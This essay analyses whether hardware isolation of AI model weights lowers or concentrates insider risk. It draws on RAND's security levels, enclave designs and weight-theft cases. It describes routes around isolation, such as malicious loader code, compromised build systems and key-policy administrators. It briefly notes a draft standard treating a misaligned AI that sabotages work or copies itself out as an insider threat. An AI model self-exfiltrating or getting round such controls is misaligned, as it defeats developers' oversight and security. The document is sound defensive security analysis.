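# Whether hardware isolation of AI model weights lowers insider risk or concentrates it in fewer people

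## How hardware isolation changes who can read model weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. Hardware isolation, also called confidential computing, keeps the weights unreadable outside protected hardware that runs only approved code. Developers of the most capable models are working on it to defend against outside hackers and misuse by people with legitimate access. Hardware isolation prevents most employees from copying the weights, but a smaller group still writes the approved code and decides which code is approved. It is an open question whether relying so heavily on that group makes the weights safer.

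### Who can copy the weights without isolation

A stolen copy of a model's weights is valuable because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its computations, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. These prices are from 2024, but the argument depends only on the gap between them.

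A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has taken a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that individuals and firms can customise weights once a developer has released them. Someone with a stolen copy can do the same. However, frontier weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

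Many people have been in a position to make that transfer. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the RAND study, Nevo, the study's lead author, said that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought most serious about security. He named model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, and granted that their jobs in some sense required it. The administrators of the underlying machines, who often work for a cloud provider, have also been in that position.

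Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but the weights must be decrypted in memory while the model runs, because it computes with their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still far too slow for large AI models. Anyone who controls a machine while the model runs on it therefore has plaintext access, meaning they can read or copy the unencrypted weights. Hardware isolation takes advantage of the fact that most work with weights, as RAND noted, does not require free read access to all of them.

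### From source code to decrypted weights

Hardware isolation relies mainly on the enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor, virtual machine or accelerator (the specialised chip that does most of a model's arithmetic). Even the operating system of the surrounding machine cannot read the enclave's memory. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains how weights are loaded into an enclave. Anthropic's companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), describes the version the company was building at the time.

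The developer first encrypts the finished weights. The encrypted file can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, and the storage administrators can then no longer read the weights. The training team still can, unless the developer destroys the unencrypted original or also trains the model inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference, which means running a finished model, and warn that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat it.

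Engineers then write the loader, the program that will run in the enclave. It decrypts the weights, starts the model, and passes prompts in and answers out. Outsiders can audit it because it contains no secrets. Anthropic keeps its loader small and leaves most of the serving software outside it, where engineers can change that software often without affecting the security of the weights. Those engineers can no longer read the unencrypted weights. The loader's authors and reviewers don't need to see the weights either, but they decide what the loader does with the weights after decrypting them. In Anthropic's design, the loader accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed whatever runs.

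The build turns the reviewed source code into a finished program and computes its measurement, a set of short digital fingerprints that change if the program changes. Nobody loses access at this stage, but whoever controls the build system gains the power to decide what goes into the finished program, which may not match the source that the reviewers read. For this reason, the design paper calls the build environment "an extremely fruitful target". One remedy is a reproducible build, in which a second party independently compiles the same source and compares the results. Whoever controls the signing key decides which finished program carries the developer's approval.

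Next the host machine starts the enclave. The hardware measures the code as it loads and issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. The cloud administrators lose plaintext access at this step because the enclave's memory is encrypted and the usual debugging tools do not work on it. They can still shut the enclave down or interfere with its traffic. The hardware supplier keeps more power than they do, because anyone holding its private signing key could forge attestations.

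The hardware proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If reviewers approved a loader that secretly copied the weights to an outside server, the chip would still measure that loader correctly and sign a valid attestation. Old software can create the same problem without anyone acting dishonestly. If a developer retires a version of the loader because of a security flaw but forgets to revoke its permission to decrypt the weights, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation, and exploit the flaw.

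A separate system called a key service holds the decryption key. It compares the attestation with the key release policy, which specifies which attested code may receive the key. Under ordinary encryption, an attacker who obtains the key can read the weights. Here nobody needs to know the key, and access depends on what the policy permits. Engineers who used to handle keys lose plaintext access, but the policy's administrators effectively keep it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that whoever may edit the policy "can technically decrypt the model architecture & weights".

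Who can get the key then depends largely on where the key service runs. Running it in the developer's cloud account is convenient, but the cloud provider and the account's administrators could reach the key. Running it on a machine the developer owns removes that exposure, but the developer must then build a secure key service unaided, which is hard. If the service runs inside an enclave, the key never leaves the enclave, though some current enclaves lack the permanent storage this would need. Anthropic was also looking at having other parties validate the code and run independent key services, which would move part of the decision outside the company.

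If the attestation satisfies the policy, the key service sends the decryption key to the enclave, encrypted with a one-time public key that the enclave included in its attestation. The host machine relays only the encrypted message, so the operators of the host and the network can't read the key by monitoring it.

Inside the enclave, the loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and runs the model, and only outputs leave. The weights can stay encrypted on the way to the accelerator if it has its own enclave. Otherwise, engineers can attach it to the processor's enclave, which the design paper describes as "not airtight". Most employees now have roughly the same access as customers, who can send prompts and read answers. An interpretability researcher who wants to examine the weights directly needs approval for the code that does so, which means the loader's reviewers also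 decide what counts as an output. Anthropic has suggested also limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold decrypted weights.

Hardware isolation protects a company's model weights but not its algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. According to a later RAND report, these insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, where an enclave cannot protect them.

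NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says the technology "minimizes who must be trusted". That is fair, but some people must still be trusted because they write or review enclave code, run its build system, sign releases, administer the key release policy or hold emergency access. The debate about hardware isolation is mostly about these controlling roles.

### How much of this was in use by 2026

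In mid-2024 RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but judged it "not production-ready". A year later Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported it and that methods for sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not yet well established. Anthropic would therefore rely for now on its cloud providers to secure the physical data centre and the software that separates virtual machines. Under that interim design, some people at the cloud provider would still have a possible route to the weights, which a complete design would close. Anthropic called its post a sketch of early research and declined to forecast the outcome.

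By 2026, confidential computing had moved closer to production. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports major collaborations under way between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic, to bring it to production inference. The paper still calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". It lists possible obstacles, including managing keys at scale and investigating a security incident when nobody may look inside the enclave. It also notes that most of the effort concerns inference, although training pipelines handle equally sensitive material.

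NVIDIA's undated document makes stronger claims. It presents a validated design for enterprise data centres that "now delivers" an enclave able to run frontier models, with attestation and key management included. But NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the document names no developer whose weights run in it. The hardware is on sale and the large companies are building with it, but none of these documents reports a frontier developer serving its main models entirely from isolated accelerators. The documents don't cover the whole industry, but there is very little direct experience to draw on, so evidence about the people in controlling roles has to come largely from other fields.

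### Insiders and the two claims

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, but it is not always clear whose staff the term covers. Anthropic's security policy in 2025 did not commit the company, at its then-current level of protection, to stopping "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people with standing access to systems that process weights or the ability to request it. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a forum post, objected to extending the term to employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres host the models. In the ensuing discussion, Habryka guessed that a narrow reading would cover 50 to 100 people and the broad one 2,000 to 3,000. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights, and Habryka replied that access to the machines was what mattered.

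Neither figure is a measurement. The broad reading is still more useful for judging hardware isolation, because a cloud provider's administrators are among the first people an enclave is supposed to shut out. Counting only the developer's own staff would miss part of the benefit.

Some insiders act on their own initiative, out of grievance, conviction or a wish for money. Others are recruited or coerced. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that recruiters seldom ask a person outright to betray everything. They build a story around what the employee already believes, for instance that AI should be open to all or that its progress should slow down, and begin by asking for favours that seem harmless but later become material for blackmail. Some states threaten relatives. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, needed no such pressure. She openly opposed US policy in Central America, and after Cuban intelligence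 approached her, she passed it secrets from 1985 to 2001.

A placed insider works for the adversary from the first day on the job. Nevo's example is Kim Philby, whom the Soviet Union recruited as a student at Cambridge and directed towards the most sensitive parts of the British government. Nevo had no good estimate of how often adversaries place insiders, and both of his historical cases come from government service. The same methods would work at an AI company, since they require only a person with access and a patient adversary, but two famous spies don't show how common placed insiders are among its engineers.

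Insider risk depends on how many people have access, how likely each is to abuse it, and how much harm each could do. Nevo illustrated the first two factors with a company whose chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. The chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one leak. The 98% figure is Nevo's assumption, and the calculation treats each employee's loyalty as independent and leaves out differences in harm.

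Hardware isolation reduces the number of people with plaintext access. It is harder to tell how it affects the chance that any one of them will give in to outside pressure, or the harm that person could do. A foreign intelligence service that once had hundreds of employees to target may put all its effort into a dozen, making each more likely to give in. Each may also be able to do more harm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one loader can serve many different models, so a person who corrupts it could expose every model it loads, while a researcher with ordinary access might have reached only one. However, someone in a controlling role may be unable to act alone if colleagues actually check the work.

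One claim is that hardware isolation lowers insider risk because it cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from hundreds to a few. The developer can then vet and monitor those few and have them check one another. The rival claim is that isolation concentrates the risk, because an adversary knows which few people to pursue and each of them may be able to expose more than an ordinary employee could.

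## What the RAND security levels assume about insiders

RAND's 2024 study sorts the protection of model weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and hardware isolation first appears at SL4. A developer at that level must also meet every requirement of the lower levels, including an insider threat programme, so isolation adds to controls on staff rather than replacing them. The study is much less definite about the people who write, audit and sign the code that runs in an enclave, though the competing claims about isolation mostly concern them.

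### How RAND built the scale

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had worked at such companies. Six came from government national security work and six from the security industry. Only two specialised in insider threats, so few specialists informed the requirements for staff. The experts generally agreed, however, that insiders were a significant source of risk.

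RAND then listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for unpublicized cases. Five of the 38 work through people or institutions, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

The attackers fall into five classes of operational capacity, which differ in staff, time, money and access.

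| Class | People | Time | Budget | Access and infrastructure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access |
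| OC3, insiders | An employee | Not specified | Far less than a syndicate | Significant access |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

Each attacker class can do everything the classes below it can do. Each security level can likely stop the class with the same number, so SL3 can likely stop OC3. RAND claims less for SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. One such insider is a senior member of the research team, who has little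 money for an operation but a lot of access.

### What the feasibility scores measure

RAND's experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The scores represent bands of 20 percentage points, from a chance of success of up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. They do not measure how risk differs before and after isolation.

Each score is the chance that a single operation using that method succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. An operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it does not reach them. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it describes the most capable member of the attacker class.

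Bribery by an OC3 attacker, for instance, scores 4, or 60% to 80%, but the company in the scoring exercise has neither isolation nor an insider programme, and the bribe may achieve only one of several steps needed to steal the weights. The score therefore isn't the chance that a criminal group steals isolated weights by bribing an engineer. It also doesn't account for how many attempts a company will face, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

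The scores are also rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave only qualitative feedback, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. Experts disagreed far more about methods that work through people than about hacking.

RAND still used the scores to set the levels, generally placing a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. By this rule, defences against bribery and extortion belong at SL3. Placing a candidate scores only 1 for OC3 attackers but 3 for OC4, so defences against planted employees belong at SL4. SL3 should therefore stop a disgruntled, bribed or threatened employee, but not someone who took the job as a spy, although its background checks would also catch some planted candidates.

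### What each level requires

SL1 and SL2 offer little protection against a dishonest employee. At SL1, the developer trusts its staff to keep sensitive data on company devices. At SL2, it keeps the weights off laptops, requires hardware security keys, and logs every sensitive interaction in a record that nobody can edit. SL2 defines sensitive interactions to include accessing the weights, changing code that can access them, and changing any code or settings that affect the system's security. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

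At SL3, nobody may directly read any copy of the weights. Some staff can use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as sending text to the model and receiving its answer. Researchers who need more freedom may run any code, but that code can output only a little data. Those who need unlimited output must work on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

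RAND caps the number of people who may use the more flexible options. At most 100 may run code with limited output, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must also approve each full copy.

The output limits work much better against one insider than against many. RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher and, as an example, 50 accounts. If the weights total one terabyte, one researcher would need 1,000 months to take everything, while all 50 together would need 20. RAND also advises assuming that a tenth of the data, or less, might be enough for a useful copy. Taking a tenth would require 100 months for one researcher and two months for the group. The same passage proposes an overall limit of under 1% of the weights per year, so even the group would need at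 least a decade to take a tenth. But for a one-terabyte model, 50 full quotas would total 60 times that limit, so a developer can't adopt both figures and would be safer with the overall limit.

The remaining SL3 requirements concern supervision. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no exceptions or workarounds, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect. The developer runs a background check on everyone and, twice a year, more thoroughly screens anyone who can reach the weights or "any sensitive systems". An outside team tests the defences using employee credentials. The developer must also maintain two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

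SL4 adds confidential computing and a stricter insider programme with two tiers. The tier for employees with access to internal systems is modelled on the policy that the US government requires for handling classified data. The tier for people with direct access to the weights is modelled on the reliability programme for people who work with US nuclear weapons. RAND also calls for occasional integrity testing of employees. It concedes that such tests may predict little, but reports that some forms deter misconduct.

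SL4 also requires four independent security layers, and guards who prevent any one person or pair from reaching the hardware without further approval. Staff must have instructions for reporting outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official seems to be involved in illegitimate access. This is one of the few requirements aimed at senior insiders.

At SL5, even authorised people are not allowed to work on the system alone. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support to make it harder to threaten or extort them. The number of independent layers rises to eight.

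SL5 also includes an irrecoverable key policy, under which a lost password or security key cannot be recovered, the data it protects are lost too, and nobody can escalate a request for access. This removes one of the controlling roles, the holders of emergency access, so an adversary has no such person to recruit. However, a simple mistake could destroy the developer's data. The policy also does not protect against an engineer who alters the code that legitimately receives the key.

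RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

### Whether the requirements cover enclave code authors and signers

For confidential computing, SL4 requires an enclave that resists physical attack, which accelerator enclaves did not do in 2024. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. The enclave may run only "prespecified and audited signed code", which decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the response.

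RAND does not say who audits or signs this code, or how many people must agree first. Its general rules for sensitive code cover some of this. Two people must approve a change, and at SL4 at least 24 hours must pass between proposal and approval, so that several people can see the change and block it. RAND intends the delay to stop an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and pushes a change through overnight. The delay also gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change by an engineer, but it doesn't help if reviewers don't recognize the change as harmful.

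The vetting rules fit these roles less well. SL4 reserves its strictest programme for people with direct access to the weights. In an isolated system, the loader's programmers, the build administrators and the signers can expose the weights without having direct access to them. Read literally, SL4 would put these people in the ordinary tier. SL3's wording covers them better because "any sensitive systems" would presumably include a build server and a signing key. A developer can fix this by vetting people according to what they could do to the weights, but SL4 doesn't require it.

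RAND caps how many people may work with the weights, but for code approval it sets only a minimum of two people. It does not limit how many engineers may propose or review changes. This is defensible, because more reviewers may catch more mistakes. But a developer could meet every cap on access and still have a large team able to change the loader.

A key that never leaves one enclave cannot unlock the same encrypted file on hundreds of machines, so a large service must either share the key or encrypt the weights separately for each machine. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic handles this with a key release policy, but RAND's requirements for confidential computing do not mention the people who administer such a policy.

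SL4 also reduces how much depends on the signers by requiring hardware to limit the total data leaving the protected system, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. A malicious loader that passed review could then leak the weights only slowly. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits, with some considering them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thinking them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The case for them seems stronger once the developer has isolated the weights, because a hardware limit still works when the approved code is malicious.

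At SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights inside specialised devices that can run and fine-tune a model but do nothing else. The hardware would enforce these restrictions, so no one could lift them by signing new software. Some of the signers' power would pass to the people who design and build the devices. RAND knew of no existing implementation and left open how such devices would share weights during training.

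### A lone employee and a recruited one

A disgruntled employee belongs to OC3. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same employee, the operation belongs to OC4 or OC5, which SL3 is not meant to stop. The employee's job, access and record may be identical in both cases, and the employer may be unable to tell them apart. To choose a security level, a developer therefore has to judge who might approach its staff, because looking at the staff themselves is not enough.

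SL3 is designed to protect against an employee who acts alone or whom a criminal group has bribed. If isolation gives a state more reason to pursue the few engineers in controlling roles, those roles need SL4 or SL5 protection, even if the rest of the company does not.

RAND also wants independent layers of security, each able to survive the complete failure of all the others. It treats the failure of one layer as a failure of the system's security. Its stated reason for having several layers is that attackers may know of software flaws that the defenders do not. It does not require different people to administer each layer, and an administrator who runs two of them could undo both.

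RAND treats the levels as cumulative. Spending on defences against hacking does not make up for weak defences against human intelligence, the study's term for methods that work through people. A developer with working enclaves but no insider programme has therefore not reached SL4, or even SL3. It may still be right to start on the enclaves, because RAND advises organisations that must climb several levels within a few years to begin the slow, advanced measures alongside the basic ones.

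### The dispute over the "low tens"

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the "low tens". Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND left the conflict unresolved. Of its SL3 caps, only the 20-person limit on who may copy the weights comes close to the low tens. Its main answer was that restricted interfaces ease the conflict, because researchers can keep working with a model they cannot easily copy.

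Hardware isolation could restrict access further by letting hundreds of employees use a model whose weights none of them can read. The number of people with authorised access would then no longer be a useful measure of insider risk, because it could fall to zero while a dozen engineers could still change the loader or the key release policy. Counting the people in these controlling roles would make more sense. The published account of the dispute does not show whether the experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens would accept a dozen people in those roles.

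There was broad agreement on SL1 and SL2, but views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the belief that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lists of security measures for the higher levels are compromises between these views, so they are weaker evidence of what would stop a state than their detail suggests.

### The draft SL5 standard

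Since 2025 a separate non-profit project, the SL5 Task Force, has been trying to turn SL5 into something a company could build. It brings together security staff from AI developers, data centre operators, chip suppliers and former officials. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is dated March 2026 and came out in May. The task force aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

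The document is version 0.1, a preliminary, non-binding draft. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The additions cover only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and the organisation needed for vetting. If the draft leaves something out, a later version or the NIST catalogue may cover it.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes one important improvement on RAND's treatment of insiders. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on access to security-critical infrastructure as well as to the models. A build administrator who never touches the weights could therefore still face strict vetting. Important operations on the weights require two people, at least one of them from the top level. The draft describes people at that level as weight custodians, but a separate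 document defines who belongs to it, so it is unclear from the draft alone whether a release signer does.

The draft also tightens the rules for code. Systems with direct access to weights sit in "Weight Enclaves". The name is confusing, because these are whole isolated networks within one facility, not protected areas of a chip. The draft allows only tested and signed code to run there and forbids interactive programming. For signing, Thiergart and colleagues refer to a control in the NIST catalogue but add no guidance. Two years after RAND asked for signed code, the draft still lets the developer choose who holds the signing key.

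It also identifies a way for approved code to leak data. Several operations may each be harmless but expose data when someone combines them, and according to Thiergart and colleagues, current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this. Honest reviewers could check and sign every operation and still let the weights out. That weakens any scheme that relies mainly on careful approval by a small group.

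This is one reason the hardware limit on outgoing data is central to the draft. Thiergart and colleagues want it to prevent theft even when other measures fail and nobody notices the attempt. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must legitimately leave. The draft sets no figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

One of RAND's conditions for enclaves also remained unmet. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial suppliers still exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. They also list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough against a top-priority state operation, or whether governments must get involved.

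The draft extends protection beyond weights to research and software. It also treats a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage work or try to copy itself to outside systems, as a distinct form of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specific to such models.

### What developers have committed to

No developer has to follow RAND's levels. When RAND (2024) announced the study on 30 May, it described the benchmarks as guidelines, not part of a compliance regime. In the study, RAND noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies linking a model's capabilities to safety requirements, but that such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for those plans.

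RAND's announcement named insider threat programmes, confidential computing and reducing the number of authorised people among its priorities, and said all of its priorities were feasible within a year. That was too optimistic for confidential computing, since Gekker and colleagues still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems in 2026.

A developer's security commitments can differ from RAND's levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, did not commit the company to stopping sophisticated insiders. RAND's example of an insider at SL3 is a senior member of the research team, who could easily count as sophisticated under that policy, so on this point the commitment fell short of SL3. The company may still have had defences against such people, but it had not promised they would work.

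At SL3, RAND's scale requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself. Although it is disputed whether employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as insiders, a developer following the scale could not exclude them just because they work for another company.

The draft standard shows that developers are interested, but not that they have accepted its terms. Thiergart and colleagues thank the chief information security officer (CISO) of OpenAI, a deputy CISO at Anthropic and a former CISO of Google DeepMind, but warn that being listed does not imply endorsement. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated web page by the SL5 Task Force, states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. The group expects that, on the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before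 any developer reaches SL5.

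## The argument that fewer people with access means less risk

RAND treats a cut in the number of people who can reach a model's weights as one safeguard among many. The main argument for hardware isolation relies on that cut much more heavily. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person needs plaintext access to copy a model's weights.
2. Hardware isolation takes plaintext access away from most staff.
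3. Everyone who loses access takes away some chance of betrayal, carelessness or stolen credentials.
4. The developer can watch the few who remain more closely.
5. The total risk of losing the weights therefore falls.

Part of the argument follows from logic alone. If everyone else behaves as before, removing some people's access can't raise the chance that someone exposes the weights. This is true even when employees influence one another, so it doesn't depend on Nevo's assumption that each person's loyalty is independent of the rest.

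The argument assumes that everyone who has access after isolation also had it before. This may not be true, because isolation creates new jobs, such as administering the key release policy, and some of the people who fill them may never have had a route to the weights. A few newcomers probably wouldn't cancel the reduction in risk at a company where hundreds of employees had plaintext access, but they might at one where only ten did.

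### How many people have access at the start

The gain from isolation depends on how many people lose access, and developers don't publish that number. The most detailed recent account of internal access is a Reuters investigation of OpenAI, which NDTV carried in November 2026, after prosecutors had charged one of the company's engineers with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation had been on GitHub and Slack. The repository was so dense that it may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them.

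OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. If so, the broad access covered code and research, and the investigation does not show how many people could read the weights. Nevo's estimate of hundreds is the better starting figure, although it is one expert's impression of companies he did not name.

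According to the investigation, employees often modified the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, and three of the sources said nobody consistently checked those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Testing in a sandbox requires a running model, so a badly secured sandbox could offer a route to the weights even if the stored file is well guarded. Isolation would close that route only if the model under test also ran inside an enclave.

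### What employees can take without plaintext access

Copying weights requires plaintext access, but insiders at AI companies can steal other things, and apparently did in the two best-documented recent cases.

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had taken hundreds of confidential documents about AI chip technology to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The documents totaled more than 2,000 pages, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026).

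Ding's job was to write software that helped graphics processors run machine learning more efficiently. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reported that the stolen material covered those processors, Google's own AI chips and its networking hardware. A Justice Department official told reporters that Ding had "abused his privileged access" (The Washington Times, 2026). That access was to documents, so isolating Google's model weights would not have stopped him. An enclave that runs a model does not protect the design documents for the chips it runs on.

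In the second case, a civil suit, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, a researcher and one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, of copying trade secrets from his work laptop to storage he controlled. Li helped train xAI's model, Grok, and had access to components across the company's whole technology stack. According to the complaint, he copied the files on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present.

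A court issued a temporary restraining order against Li after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim, according to *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, a blog post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, not Li's, and the judge reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

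xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its account of the copying refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" and does not mention weights. If Li took code and documents, isolation would have made no difference. If he did take weights, isolation would have stopped him only if no readable copy had ever reached his laptop.

An adversary can obtain some valuable knowledge without even a laptop. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's study of weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. They held a workshop with 20 experts and listed 44 ways an adversary might obtain this knowledge. Six were new or took a new form compared with the list for weights, and they include hiring or questioning former employees, drawing people out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

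The most valuable ideas are often short. Workshop participants thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An employee can remember an idea that short, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop it from leaking.

How much this weakens the case for isolation depends on who the thief is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen technique can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group would therefore usually gain more from the weights. A state with its own AI companies might prefer the techniques, and isolating the weights would give it another reason to pursue them. Protecting the weights also helps protect the techniques slightly,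 because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Their list also includes model extraction, in which someone reconstructs a model's abilities from its answers. This doesn't require access to the unencrypted weights, so employees and customers can still do it when the weights are isolated. It usually produces an imitation of the model, which is a smaller loss than the theft of the weights.

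### Copies outside the enclave

Isolation takes plaintext access away from most staff only if they can't reach another copy of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a way to bypass access controls altogether. The two best-known leaks of model weights both involved copies that a developer had deliberately given to outsiders.

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The leak apparently came from one of the copies Meta had distributed, so stronger isolation inside Meta would not have helped. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers send prompts to the model, or given them encrypted weights that only approved enclaves at their institutions could decrypt. But few researchers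 would have had suitable hardware for enclaves in 2023, and those who wanted to study or modify the weights directly would have lost much of the benefit of the release.

The Mistral leak is a better case for isolation. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. If Mistral had made the customer run the model in an enclave and released the key only to approved code, the employee would have had only an encrypted file. Isolating the weights on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the leak.

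None of these four cases is known to involve an employee copying weights from the developer's own servers, which isolation is mainly designed to prevent. This is only weak evidence against isolation, because companies have little reason to publicise such thefts. The cases do show that a developer can lose a model through a partner even if its own servers are secure.

### How much risk leaves with each person

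Employees can expose the weights without meaning to. Hacktron AI, a security company, told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems including the shared code repository. An intruder who takes over an account gets its owner's access, so the intruder cannot read the weights through the account of an employee who lacks access to them.

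The number of people with access is a reasonable guide to this kind of risk, because an attacker can try many accounts and needs only one to work. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, or use social engineering to trick people into giving access. They were rating threats to algorithmic insights, but the same mistakes can expose weights.

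Headcount is a less reliable guide to the risk of deliberate betrayal. Cutting access by 90% removes 90% of that risk only if the people who lose access were, on average, as dangerous as those who keep it. A developer may remove access from staff who rarely used it and leave it with the few who know the system best, who are better able to copy the weights unnoticed. An adversary placing a spy would try to get them into one of the jobs that still carry access, so removing access from everyone else doesn't reduce that danger much. Total risk still falls if the remaining people behave as before, but by a smaller proportion than headcount does.

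### How the NSA tried to cut its administrators

The closest precedent for such a cut comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked classified documents about its surveillance programmes. He was one of about 1,000 system administrators who ran the agency's networks.

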